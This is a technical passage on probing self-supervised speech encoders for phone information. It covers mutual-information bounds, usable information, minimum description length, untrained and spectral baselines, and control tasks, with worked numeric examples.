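H(*Y*) takes only a count of the labels. H(*Y*|*X*) depends on the true probability *p*(*y*|*x*) of each label given each vector, which is unknown. A probe supplies a substitute, the probability *q*(*y*|*x*) that comes out of its softmax. The probe's cross-entropy loss, measured here in bits, splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(*Y*|*X*) + average of log₂(*p*(*y*|*x*) ÷ *q*(*y*|*x*)).

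The second part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as H(*Y*|*X*), which gives

I(*Y*;*X*) ≥ H(*Y*) − cross-entropy.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues derived this bound for probes on text encoders in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). Liu, Yeh and Glass applied the bound to speech frames and phone labels in *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective* (2024).

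The 1,000 invented frames used earlier to compare two probes consist of 500 of the vowel iy, 450 of s and 50 of zh. Their label entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.23 bits. Software normally computes the loss with natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. If a probe's average loss on these frames is 0.25, that is 0.36 bits, and the vectors contain at least 1.23 − 0.36 = 0.87 bits about the label, or 71% of the label entropy.

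The bound is valid only when the loss is measured on held-out frames. On its own training frames, a probe with enough parameters can push the loss close to zero, and the bound would then be nearly H(*Y*) even if the labels were random. A badly calibrated probe can make the bound too low. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001, that one frame adds 13.3 bits to the total loss, as much information as the labels of eleven frames contain in the example above. A few such mistakes can make the bound negative, and it is then useless because mutual information is never negative. With forced alignment, the bound measures information about the aligner's labels, including its timing errors.

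Liu, Yeh and Glass trained a linear probe and a three-layer network on each encoder's last layer. They used LibriSpeech's development recordings for training and its "other" test set to measure the bound. DinoSR is a more recent encoder that also predicts cluster numbers for masked frames.

| Encoder | Linear probe (bits) | Three-layer probe (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 3.50 | 3.52 |
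| HuBERT Base | 3.73 | 3.75 |
| WavLM Base | 3.80 | 3.82 |
| DinoSR Base | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.81 | 3.87 |
| HuBERT Large | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| WavLM Large | 3.87 | 3.94 |

The stronger probe adds between 0.02 and 0.07 bits, so a linear probe can find nearly everything the stronger one can at the last layer of these encoders. Among encoders of the same size, those with higher bounds have lower phone error rates on SUPERB. Liu and colleagues do not report H(*Y*), so readers cannot tell what share of the label information the 3.50 to 3.94 bits make up.

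Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, reach the same bound by a different route. They start from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which works with any function *T* that assigns a score to a pair of vector and label:

I(*Y*;*X*) ≥ average of *T* over real pairs − log(average of e^*T* over shuffled pairs).

In a shuffled pair, the label comes from another, randomly chosen frame. The right-hand side is large when real pairs score high and shuffled pairs score low, and the best possible *T* makes the two sides equal. A linear probe scores every pair of vector and class, so it can serve as *T*, and ordinary softmax training is a version of the same optimisation. The formula puts no limit on the form of *T*, and Choi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers and a fine-tuned network all estimate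 the same quantity from below and differ only in how close they get.

### How much accuracy tells us about information

Most phone probing papers report accuracy and leave out the cross-entropy. To find out how much is lost, Choi and colleagues assume *C* classes, an accuracy of *a* and a smallest probability *ε* that the probe ever gives to a correct label. When the probe is right, the correct class has the highest probability, which is at least 1/*C*. When it is wrong, the correct class has at most half. The probe's information estimate must then lie between

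H(*Y*) − *a* log₂ *C* + (1 − *a*) log₂ *ε* and H(*Y*) − (1 − *a*).

With 39 classes, 85% accuracy and *ε* = 0.001, the lower limit is H(*Y*) − 0.85 × 5.29 − 0.15 × 9.97 = H(*Y*) − 5.99 bits. The entropy of 39 classes is at most log₂ 39 = 5.29 bits, so the lower limit is negative whatever the label frequencies are. The upper limit is H(*Y*) − 0.15 bits. An accuracy of 85% is therefore compatible with an estimate close to the maximum or below zero. A softmax has no built-in smallest probability, and lowering *ε* to one in a million reduces the lower limit to H(*Y*) − 7.48 bits.

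The worst case would require an unusual probe that gives the correct class a probability barely above 1/39 whenever it is right. More ordinary probes with equal accuracy can still differ a lot in cross-entropy. Suppose one probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the 85% of frames it gets right and 0.10 on the rest. Its cross-entropy is 0.56 bits. A second probe with the same accuracy gives the correct label 0.50 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, so its cross-entropy is 1.85 bits. Their information estimates differ by 1.29 bits, over four times the gap between the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM in the table.

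Accuracy alone guarantees almost nothing about a probe's cross-entropy, or about the information estimate based on it. High accuracy does guarantee that the vectors themselves contain a good deal of information about the labels, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum. If someone has the probe's guesses and needs the correct labels, a message must state whether each guess is right, which takes 0.61 bits per frame at 85% accuracy. For the 15% of guesses that are wrong, it must also name one of the 38 other classes, which takes at most 5.25 bits. The total is at most 0.61 + 0.15 × 5.25 = 1.40 bits per frame, so the vectors contain at least H(*Y*) − 1.40 bits about the labels. If H(*Y*) is 4.9 bits, that is at least 3.5 bits.

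The cross-entropy is still worth reporting, because training computes it anyway and it usually gives a tighter bound than Fano's inequality.

### Linear separability and the margin

Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate every vector of one class from every vector of the other. With more classes, some *W* and *b* must give every frame's correct class the highest score. A linear probe can then reach 100% accuracy, so the vectors fully determine the labels. If the best linear probe on a speech encoder scores 85%, the phones are not linearly separable in this sense. Researchers also treat separability as a matter of degree, as Alain and Bengio do when they describe a layer's level of linear separability. Used that way, the term means little more than a low probe loss.

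Linear separability on the training frames alone is weak evidence that a probe has found phoneme information, because in 768 dimensions any labelling of 769 vectors into two classes is linearly separable unless the vectors all lie on one hyperplane.

Choi and colleagues propose defining a "good" representation by the margin between separable classes. They prove that, for two equally common and linearly separable classes, the probe's estimate of the mutual information is off by less than e^(−*d*) nats if the correct class always outscores the other by at least *d*. With *d* = 1 the error is below 0.37 nats (0.53 bits), and with *d* = 5 it is below 0.007 nats (0.01 bits).

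The published proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction in one step. This inequality compares the average of a curved function with the function of the average. The result still holds for the softmax loss that probes use. If the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by at least *d*, the loss on each frame is at most log(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is less than e^(−*d*). The two classes are separable and equally common, so the true information is log 2 and the error in the estimate equals the average loss.

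The margin in the theorem is a difference between scores, so scaling up the probe's weights enlarges it. Suppose the classes are separated by an empty band whose width is 0.5 in the units of the vectors. With a weight vector of length 2, the margin is 1 and the theorem bounds the error at 0.37. With a weight vector of length 20, the margin is 10 and the bound is 0.00005, although the encoder has not changed. On separable data, training keeps lengthening the weight vector, because doing so always reduces the loss. Given unlimited training time and no penalty on the weights, the estimate approaches the full log 2 whether the band is wide or narrow.

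In practice, weight decay and the point at which training stops set the scale, because the theorem does not. Choi and colleagues used early stopping and the default settings of the AdamW optimiser, which include some weight decay, and neither choice comes from the theory. Multiplying the encoder's vectors by ten also makes the band ten times wider, so margins are comparable between encoders only if the researcher standardises the vectors and uses the same penalty for both. Even then, the theorem does not cover phones that overlap.

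### Why linear scores can rise with depth

The data processing inequality states that if *Z* is computed from *X*, then I(*Y*;*Z*) ≤ I(*Y*;*X*). Each layer of a network is computed from the layer below, so deeper layers cannot contain more information about the label. Linear probes can still classify more accurately from deeper layers. When Alain and Bengio put them on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They explain this with a picture of a lion. A printout of the file's bytes contains at least as much information as the image, but a person who needs to recognize the lion and run away can only use the image.

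Choi and colleagues predict that a linear probe's estimate of the information in each layer rises with depth at first and then falls, peaking somewhere in the middle. The true information cannot increase with depth, but the classes may become easier to separate with a flat boundary. The paper also points out that fine-tuning all the layers above layer *i* amounts to using those layers as a very large probe on layer *i*. Such a probe should come closer to the true value than a linear one.

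They tested this on XLS-R, a multilingual speech encoder with 24 Transformer layers and 300 million parameters. The labels came from CommonPhone, a 116.5-hour speech corpus in English, German, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. They cut each word or phone out of the recording, ran only that piece through the encoder and averaged the resulting vectors over time. Removing rare classes left 76 words and 99 phones.

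For words, the linear probe's information estimate peaked in the middle layers. Fine-tuning gave higher estimates than the linear probe, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units fell between the two on the five layers where it was tested. The peak flattened as the minimum number of examples per word was raised, which left fewer, more common words. For phones, the linear estimate had no peak and did not decline with depth. The best-known curve from this analysis, with its hump in the middle layers, is therefore a result about words. In the early layers, fine-tuning had slightly lower word accuracy than the linear probe despite its higher information estimate.

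Linear probing and fine-tuning differ in more than capacity, because the fine-tuned layers presumably received the separate frames of each piece, while the linear probe received only their average. The average at one layer cannot be computed from the average at the layer below, so the data processing inequality allows the information in the average to rise from one layer to the next.

The same limit applies to ordinary frame probes. The inequality covers the whole sequence of vectors, since every vector at layer 5 is computed from the full set at layer 4. It doesn't cover a single frame, because attention computes each frame's new vector as a weighted sum over all the frames, as *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) explains. A frame can therefore gain information from its neighbours.

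The consonants p, t and k show how this could work. Each begins with a silent closure, followed by a burst that distinguishes it from the other two. LibriSpeech's aligned labels assign the same phone to the closure and the burst. A vector computed only from the silence contains little information about which consonant it belongs to, leaving up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty if the three are equally common. An attention layer can copy the missing information from the burst into the silent frame's vector, without adding information to the sequence as a whole.

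There is evidence for this kind of movement in text. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same network on three different tasks and estimated how much each word's vector revealed about the word by sorting the vectors into 10,000 clusters. In the network trained to fill in masked words, this information fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. Voita and colleagues note that an entire layer cannot regain lost information, and conclude that the recovered information must come from the other words. They warn that this quantity, mutual information, is hard to estimate from limited data. Still, filling in masked words is close to what wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn to do with sound.

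*Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2026) used the same bound with a three-layer probe on noisy recordings. A spectrogram frame scored 1.05 and HuBERT's layer 11 scored 3.47. HuBERT cannot contain more information about the phones than the whole recording does, so much of the gap probably comes from context that a single spectrogram frame lacks. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that one frame from the centre of a phone also contains features of the phones before and after it, mainly in the later layers. Rising probe scores can therefore mean that the phones became easier to separate, that the frame took in more context, or both.

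### Should a probe be simple or strong?

Alain and Bengio wanted simple probes because they worried that a probe with too many inputs would merely overfit. Large networks can learn even random labels, and a probe that does so measures nothing about the encoder.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe's accuracy can depend on its capacity. They probed ELMo, a network that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe reached 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. The linear probe reached 71.2% and the probe with a hidden layer reached 92.8%. The hidden layer thus added 0.1 points for parts of speech and 21.6 for random tags. Hewitt and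 Liang therefore recommend probes that do well on the real task and poorly on the random one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, also warns that a high score may reflect the probe's capacity.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the recommendation. Under the bound, a probe with a lower cross-entropy always gives a better estimate of information, so a researcher who wants that estimate should use the strongest probe available. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and vectors that encode it, and no reason to penalise memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. In English, the part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT, a text encoder, had a cross-entropy of 0.23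 bits. BERT's vectors therefore contained at least 3.38 bits of information about the labels, or 94% of their entropy.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Two different sentences almost never get identical vectors, so a perfect probe could in principle recover the sentence from them. The same reasoning applies to speech. Given unlimited capacity, the best possible probe on an encoder's full output could do no better than the best possible probe on the raw waveform, and a probe on a network with random weights might do just as well. If information is all that counts, there is little reason to probe an encoder. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should define "ease of extraction".

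*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) draws the opposite lesson from the same mathematics and argues that mutual information was never the goal of probing. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but people would prefer to have the decrypted one.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors contain everything that fastText's do. But for Turkish, the probe on fastText had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits and the probe on BERT 0.36, which made BERT look worse. Each figure gives a valid lower bound on the information in the vectors, but the difference between two lower bounds doesn't show which vectors contain more. Similarly, the 0.07-bit difference between HuBERT Base and WavLM Base doesn't prove that WavLM's vectors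 contain more phone information, but it is good evidence that a linear probe can extract more from them.

The right probe depends on the claim. A strong probe is better for showing that phone information has survived up to some layer, because if the probe succeeds, the information is there. But most people who run phone probes want to know whether pretraining has arranged the sounds so that a simple classifier can tell them apart, and testing that requires a simple probe, such as a linear one.

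### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this restriction into the definition of information. They start with a set of allowed predictors, written 𝒱, such as all linear probes. The 𝒱-entropy of *Y* given *X* is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the set can achieve:

H𝒱(*Y*|*X*) = min over *f* in 𝒱 of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*).

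Without the vector, the predictors have to give the same probabilities to every frame, and the lowest cross-entropy is H𝒱(*Y*). Usable information is the difference:

I𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H𝒱(*Y*) − H𝒱(*Y*|*X*).

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, 𝒱-information is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 is the set of linear probes, H𝒱(*Y*) equals H(*Y*), because a probe with zero weights can reproduce the class frequencies through its bias. The 𝒱-information is then H(*Y*) minus the best linear cross-entropy. This is the same number as the lower bound at the start, but it is now a direct estimate of how much information a linear probe can use, rather than a possibly loose bound on mutual information.

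Processing can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this for any reader who could not break the code, and an encoder can do it for a linear probe. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) corrects the wording, explaining that the inequality still holds because processing adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

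Under some conditions, including a limit on how extreme the predicted probabilities may be, the estimate has an error bound that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is smaller for simple sets of predictors than for complex ones. It assumes independent examples, so with correlated speech frames the error can be much larger than the bound.

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of 𝒱 as a hypothesis about how the vectors encode a property. They say the reasons for choosing a particular 𝒱 have to come from outside the theory. In speech, one reason to choose linear probes is that many systems built on the encoder, such as SUPERB's phone recogniser, add only a linear layer. A good linear score supports the hypothesis that each phone has a direction in the vector space along which the probe's score for that phone increases.

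Between layers of one encoder, some information can become easier for a probe to read while other information becomes harder. *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (2024) distinguishes between how much of the signal HuBERT's vectors retain, measured by predicting the spectrogram from them, and how easily probes can read particular facts from them. Between layers 4 and 9, the phone error fell from 11.6 to 7.3, while the pitch error rose from 35.7 to 41.0 and the speaker identity error rose from 4.4 to 6.5, each on its own scale.

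### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow strong probes but penalize their complexity. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label, so the total is the cross-entropy summed over all examples. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice needs extra bits to make up for that.

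In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for those that need little precision. In the online code, she sends only labels, in blocks. She sends the first, small block with a uniform code, which takes log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* classes. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. If the probe learns well from few examples, the later blocks take fewer bits.

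Suppose we send the labels of 100,000 frames, drawn from 39 classes, in blocks of 1,000, 9,000 and 90,000, using probes on two encoders. The first block takes 1,000 × log₂ 39 ≈ 5,285 bits for either encoder. On encoder A, a probe trained on the first 1,000 frames needs 1.5 bits per label for the second block, and one trained on the first 10,000 needs 1.0 for the third. The total is 5,285 + 13,500 + 90,000 = 108,785 bits. On encoder B, the probes need 3.0 and 1.4 bits per label, for a total of 158,285. If probes trained on all the frames reach the same cross-entropy on both encoders, the bound on mutual information is the same, yet B's labels take 46% more bits to send. With speech, the blocks should contain different speakers, since otherwise a probe could benefit from having been trained on the same voice or even the same vowel.

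Voita and Titov repeated the random-tag experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe's accuracy was 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy the random tags looked better encoded. The description length, measured with the online code, was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across the ten probe designs they tried on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length was also more stable across random starting weights.

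These advantages matter most for probes with hidden layers. A linear phone probe hardly depends on its starting weights, so description length would mainly add information about how many labels the probe needs. Measuring description length also still requires choosing a probe. Hewitt and colleagues point out that Alice and Bob have to agree on a family of models, and that the number of bits needed to send a model plays much the same role as the choice of 𝒱.

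Belinkov describes another proposal to report accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex, and to prefer probes that are both simple and accurate.

### What a low linear score leaves open

A low linear score doesn't show that the phone information is missing. For example, suppose an encoder represents two phones as two-dimensional vectors, with phone A always near (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and phone B always near (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. The vector determines the phone, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the linear probe with the lowest loss has zero weights and gives each phone a probability of one half, so the information a linear probe can use is zero. A probe with a small hidden layer can separate the phones perfectly.

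If a probe with a hidden layer does much better than the linear one on held-out speakers, the information is present in a form that a linear probe can't use. If both do badly, the probes may have had too few labelled frames, and plotting the score against the amount of training data would show whether the score is still rising. The labels may also be misaligned by a frame, or the information may be in the vectors of neighbouring frames, which a single-frame probe can't read. Running the same probe on eight frames at once, as Rivière and colleagues did, is a quick way to check the last possibility.

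## Baselines and control tasks

A linear probe may score well because the encoder learned phone information from speech, but there are other possible reasons. A few phones may be very common, the acoustics alone may separate the phones, or the network's design may help even before training. The probe may also have learned the task largely by itself. Researchers test these possibilities by rerunning the probe with different vectors, different labels or an untrained network.

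### The most common phone

A classifier that always predicts the most common phone shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from uneven label frequencies. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, found that the most common of their 42 labels covered 11.6% of frames in LibriSpeech's clean development set. Their linear probes reached 87% on HuBERT and 85% on wav2vec 2.0, so label frequencies explain little of either score.

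When classes are less balanced, a baseline can account for almost all of a probe's score. Ma, Ryant and Liberman (2020), in *Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties*, trained probes to tell speech from silence in six versions of TIMIT. Always answering "speech" gave an F1 score of 92.5, and a linear probe on MFCCs scored 93.3.

Some researchers account for this baseline by reporting the relative error reduction, (accuracy − majority share) ÷ (1 − majority share). For the HuBERT probe, it is (0.87 − 0.116) ÷ (1 − 0.116) = 0.85.

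### Spectral features

A probe on MFCCs or a spectrogram shows how well a linear classifier can identify phonemes from the acoustics alone. Comparing it with a probe on an encoder is fairer if both have access to similar stretches of sound. One MFCC frame covers about as much audio as one convolutional vector in wav2vec 2.0, but a vector from a Transformer layer can depend on the whole recording. Ma and colleagues joined 11 consecutive MFCC frames, spanning 135 milliseconds, and got a phone macro-F1 of 38, compared with 67 for the best pretrained encoder.

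The probes should also have similar numbers of parameters. With 39 classes, a linear probe has 546 parameters on 13 MFCCs and 29,991 on 768-dimensional vectors. Ma and colleagues reduced all their features to 400 dimensions before training the probes.

The encoder's last convolutional layer can serve as another acoustic baseline, because each of its vectors covers only 25 milliseconds. In Huo and Dunbar's tests, a linear probe on that layer scored 46% for HuBERT and 51% for wav2vec 2.0. The Transformer layers raised accuracy to 87% and 85%, but part of that gain may come from context. A spectral baseline can't show how much, because no fixed window of MFCCs gives a probe as much context as a Transformer does.

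### Untrained networks

The untrained baseline has the same architecture, frame rate, vector size and access to context as the trained encoder. If the probe scores about as well on both, training added little that the probe can use.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, pointed out that earlier phone-probing studies of speech networks, including Belinkov and Glass's, had not reported this baseline. They compared trained and untrained versions of three models:

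- a Transformer speech recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, with spectrograms and pitch features as input;
- a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with the photographs they describe, with MFCCs as input;
- a recurrent speech recogniser of nearly the same design as the caption model, trained to transcribe the same captions.

None of the three was self-supervised. Two learned from transcripts and one from images.

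Chrupała and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict the phone of a single frame. They also used representational similarity analysis, which has no classifier to train and correlates the similarity of pairs of vectors with whether the two frames have the same phone. They then repeated both analyses on whole utterances, using the average of all the vectors in a recording. The classifier predicted which phonemes occurred in the utterance, and the similarity analysis compared the similarity of two averaged vectors with that of the two phoneme strings. A learned weighted average gave more erratic results than the plain average.

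The frame classifier clearly separated the trained Transformer from the untrained one. The trained and untrained caption models had similar frame-level scores at every layer, although the trained one was somewhat better. The recurrent recogniser showed the same pattern, so the caption model's image task was probably not the cause. At the utterance level, the trained and untrained versions of both recurrent models diverged from the first recurrent layer onward. Frame-level similarity analysis gave low correlations for all the models and hardly separated trained from untrained networks.

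Similar photographs have similar captions, so the caption model's utterance vectors might have predicted the similarity of the phoneme strings only because the vectors reflected the images. They still predicted it after Chrupała and colleagues controlled for image similarity.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) recommend always running the untrained baseline, using more than one method, and adding utterance-level analysis to frame-level probes. They write that with frame classifiers alone, they would have concluded that learning has a weak effect on how recurrent models encode phonology. The gap between trained and untrained models is wider at the utterance level, but this is partly because vectors from an untrained recurrent network average out to nearly zero over a recording, so pooling removes information from the baseline. An utterance-level gap is therefore good evidence that training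 changed the vectors, but weaker evidence about how much phone information it added to each frame.

### Why random weights carry phone information

A filter with random weights still passes some frequencies better than others. The nonlinearity after it and the mixing in later layers turn its output into a crude measure of energy at those frequencies, which is also what MFCCs start from. The nonlinearity matters because the samples of a vowel look very different depending on where in its cycle a frame begins. Gemma-4-12B first applies a linear projection to each 40-millisecond stretch of samples. Rahul and colleagues found that a phone probe on the output of this projection got a macro-F1 of only 0.04, even though the projection is trained.

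Layers with random weights can also make classes easier to separate. A linear probe cannot separate the two invented phones from the previous section, with A at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and B at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Suppose a layer computes max(0, *x* + *y*) and max(0, −*x* − *y*). The two outputs add up to 2 for every A and 0 for every B, so a linear probe on them makes no errors. Random weights rarely produce such a pair, but with a few dozen random units the probe can almost always find a weighting that separates A from B.

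Context also contributes to probe accuracy on untrained networks. In a recurrent network, each vector is computed from the layer below and the same layer's previous vector, so even random weights mix in neighbouring sound. Chrupała and colleagues use this to explain why phone scores rose with depth in their untrained recurrent networks. In their untrained Transformer, attention combined all the frames of the recording from the first layer on, and phone scores stayed flat across layers.

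### Untrained and non-speech baselines for self-supervised encoders

Self-supervised encoders have generally beaten their untrained versions by a wide margin at the frame or phone level. CPC reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 27.6% for its untrained version. Chrupała and colleagues found only small gaps with recurrent networks, but CPC is also recurrent, so recurrence alone can't explain their result. A likely reason is that their untrained networks started from MFCCs, while the untrained CPC started from the waveform.

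In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024), linear probes distinguished l from r in TIMIT words with 90% to 99% accuracy on trained audio models. On untrained models, the probes reached 62% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, added a third version of HuBERT, trained on sounds other than speech, to test whether an encoder needs to be trained on speech or whether any varied audio would work. Their probes had to group the p of "peak" with the p of "speak" and separate both from the b of "beak". A probe could identify the p of "speak" just by detecting the s before it, so they added a class of other sounds that also follow an s.

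The untrained network scored above chance but well below the trained ones, and Martin and colleagues attribute its success to high-dimensional random projection. The network trained on speech and the one trained on other sounds both scored almost perfectly, so the test could not separate them. Martin and colleagues then kept only 16 principal components of the speech-trained and untrained vectors and 8 of the non-speech ones, and the speech-trained network did best. Baselines are of little use when every network scores near the maximum, but a harder test can reveal the differences. All the recordings came from a single speaker, so the experiment does not show how well the encoders work across different voices.

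de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, used a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech audio as a baseline for encoders trained on Dutch. They measured how tightly vectors with the same phone label cluster, after a linear projection chosen to separate the labels. For phones and most other linguistic categories, a speech-trained wav2vec 2.0 overtook the non-speech model after about 10,000 training steps. Up to then, its scores could have come from learning about sound in general.

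The gap between barely trained and fully trained encoders depends heavily on what the probe predicts. Tanibata and colleagues found that phone macro-F1 was about 0.18 after 100 training steps and later reached 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. For finding phone boundaries, F1 was already 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 steps and ended at 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0.

Training the encoder can also lower a probe's score. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), probes for speaker identity did worse on the later layers of trained wav2vec 2.0 than on the same layers with random weights. The paper suggests that the untrained network does well because its later layers average features over the whole utterance.

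### A supervised reference

A network trained on phone labels from the start shows roughly what the architecture can reach. If CPC's supervised counterpart had scored 65% instead of 74.6%, CPC's 64.6% would have looked close to the limit. With an untrained score as the floor and a supervised score as the ceiling, a researcher can compute

(encoder − untrained) ÷ (supervised − untrained).

For CPC this is 37.0 ÷ 47.0 = 0.79, so CPC covers about four fifths of the distance.

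An encoder pretrained on far more audio than the supervised network was trained on can exceed the supervised score, so that score is not a true maximum. A stronger probe can also narrow the gap without any change to the encoder. Researchers should therefore state how much labelled data the supervised network had, and report both raw scores alongside the ratio.

Plantinga and colleagues trained speech recognisers on one language, such as German, and then on another, such as French. To measure how much German remained, they probed for German phones and scaled the scores so that a German-only model got 100% and a French-only model, the baseline, got 0%. The French-only model had already learned about speech in general, so a score above zero pointed to something more specific. They also trained a control model on English before French. It too beat the French-only model on German phones in the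 early layers, probably because English and German are related. Across six language pairs, the models that had started with the tested language beat this control in the early and middle layers, so part of their advantage came from learning that particular language.

### Control tasks and selectivity in text

Comparing the encoder with an untrained network shows what training added. Another concern is that the probe learns the task from its labelled examples and would do so on any reasonably rich vectors. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task by giving each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) a random tag. They drew the tags according to the real tag frequencies, so the control task and the real task have similar majority baselines.

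The control labels are random, but a word keeps the same label in every context. On the control task, a probe can do no better than chance on words that were not in the training data. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with one hidden layer.

Hewitt and Liang chose probe size using selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so that it can use only ten directions in the vectors, barely changed real accuracy (97.0%) and lowered control accuracy to 64.0%. Shrinking the hidden layer of a nonlinear probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes,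 did not reliably help.

Researchers still build control tasks on word types. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns one random tag to each unique word in a part-of-speech dataset.

### Arbitrary labels for speech frames

Speech frames have no equivalent of word types to which a researcher could attach arbitrary labels, because a frame's vector is continuous and practically never recurs exactly. The obvious recurring unit in speech is the phone, but that is already the label the probe is trained to predict. Giving each phone a random label would only rename some classes and merge others, so the control task would be at least as easy as the real one.

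The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the frames, as Rahul and colleagues did for Gemma-4-12B. For every task and at each of the 49 layers, they trained a second probe on the same vectors and speaker-disjoint folds, but with shuffled labels. The phone probe trained on real labels peaked at a macro-F1 of 0.646 at layer 11. The shuffled-label probe scored 0.016 at the embedding layer and about 0.015 at the last layer, and always guessing the most common phone scored 0.003.

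The control scores are close to chance. If a classifier guesses phones at random, each as often as it occurs, its precision, recall and F1 for a phone all equal that phone's frequency. The frequencies of the 57 phones add up to 1, so their average, the macro-F1, is 1 ÷ 57 = 0.018. A shuffled control must score near this value on held-out frames because nothing in its training labels carries over to new frames. It therefore can't show how much of the real task the probe learned by itself, which Hewitt and Liang's control task was designed to measure.

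Shuffling the labels is still an easy way to check the procedure. A score well above chance on shuffled labels would suggest a mistake such as testing on training frames. Rahul and colleagues' shuffled controls for pitch and loudness sometimes had large negative scores in the deeper layers. They took this as a sign of unstable training and put little weight on single results there. The control also gives a baseline for judging weak results. At Gemma's last layer, the phone probe scored only 0.08, but this is about five times the control score. Their baselines did not include an untrained Gemma, so the study shows that phones can be decoded at layer 11, but not how much of this came from training.

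A control that shuffles labels frame by frame doesn't detect the common error of splitting training and test data at random by frame. Neighbouring frames have similar vectors, so this split puts near-copies of the training data into the test set, but their shuffled labels differ and the control stays at chance. A better control gives every frame in a phone segment the same random label. It scores at chance if the split keeps segments whole, and higher if the split divides them, because the probe can recognise a segment from its frames in the training data.

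Giving each word an arbitrary label is closer to the original control task for text. The forced alignment shows which word each frame belongs to, so all frames of "water" could get the label "s" wherever the word occurs. However, encoders represent words well enough that Huo and Dunbar's linear probes, choosing among 8,217 words, identified a frame's word with somewhat more than 90% accuracy at layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. A 39-class probe with 30,000 parameters would learn far fewer words than their probe, which had over six million, but its control score would still partly measure how well the encoder represents words.

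Another option is to sort the frames into, say, 2,000 clusters and give each cluster a random phone label. If the clusters come from the encoder's own vectors, each encoder gets a different control task, and the scores are not comparable. HuBERT was also trained to predict clusters of this kind, which could give it an advantage. Clusters of MFCCs avoid both problems because every encoder gets the same labels. A high score would mean that the vectors retain fine acoustic detail and that the probe has enough capacity to attach arbitrary labels to it. The difficulty depends on the number of clusters, so a report should include results for several cluster counts.

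| Random labels for | Does a label carry over to test data? | What a high control score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | No | A mistake such as testing on training frames |
| Phone segments | Only if the split divides segments | Leakage between training and test data |
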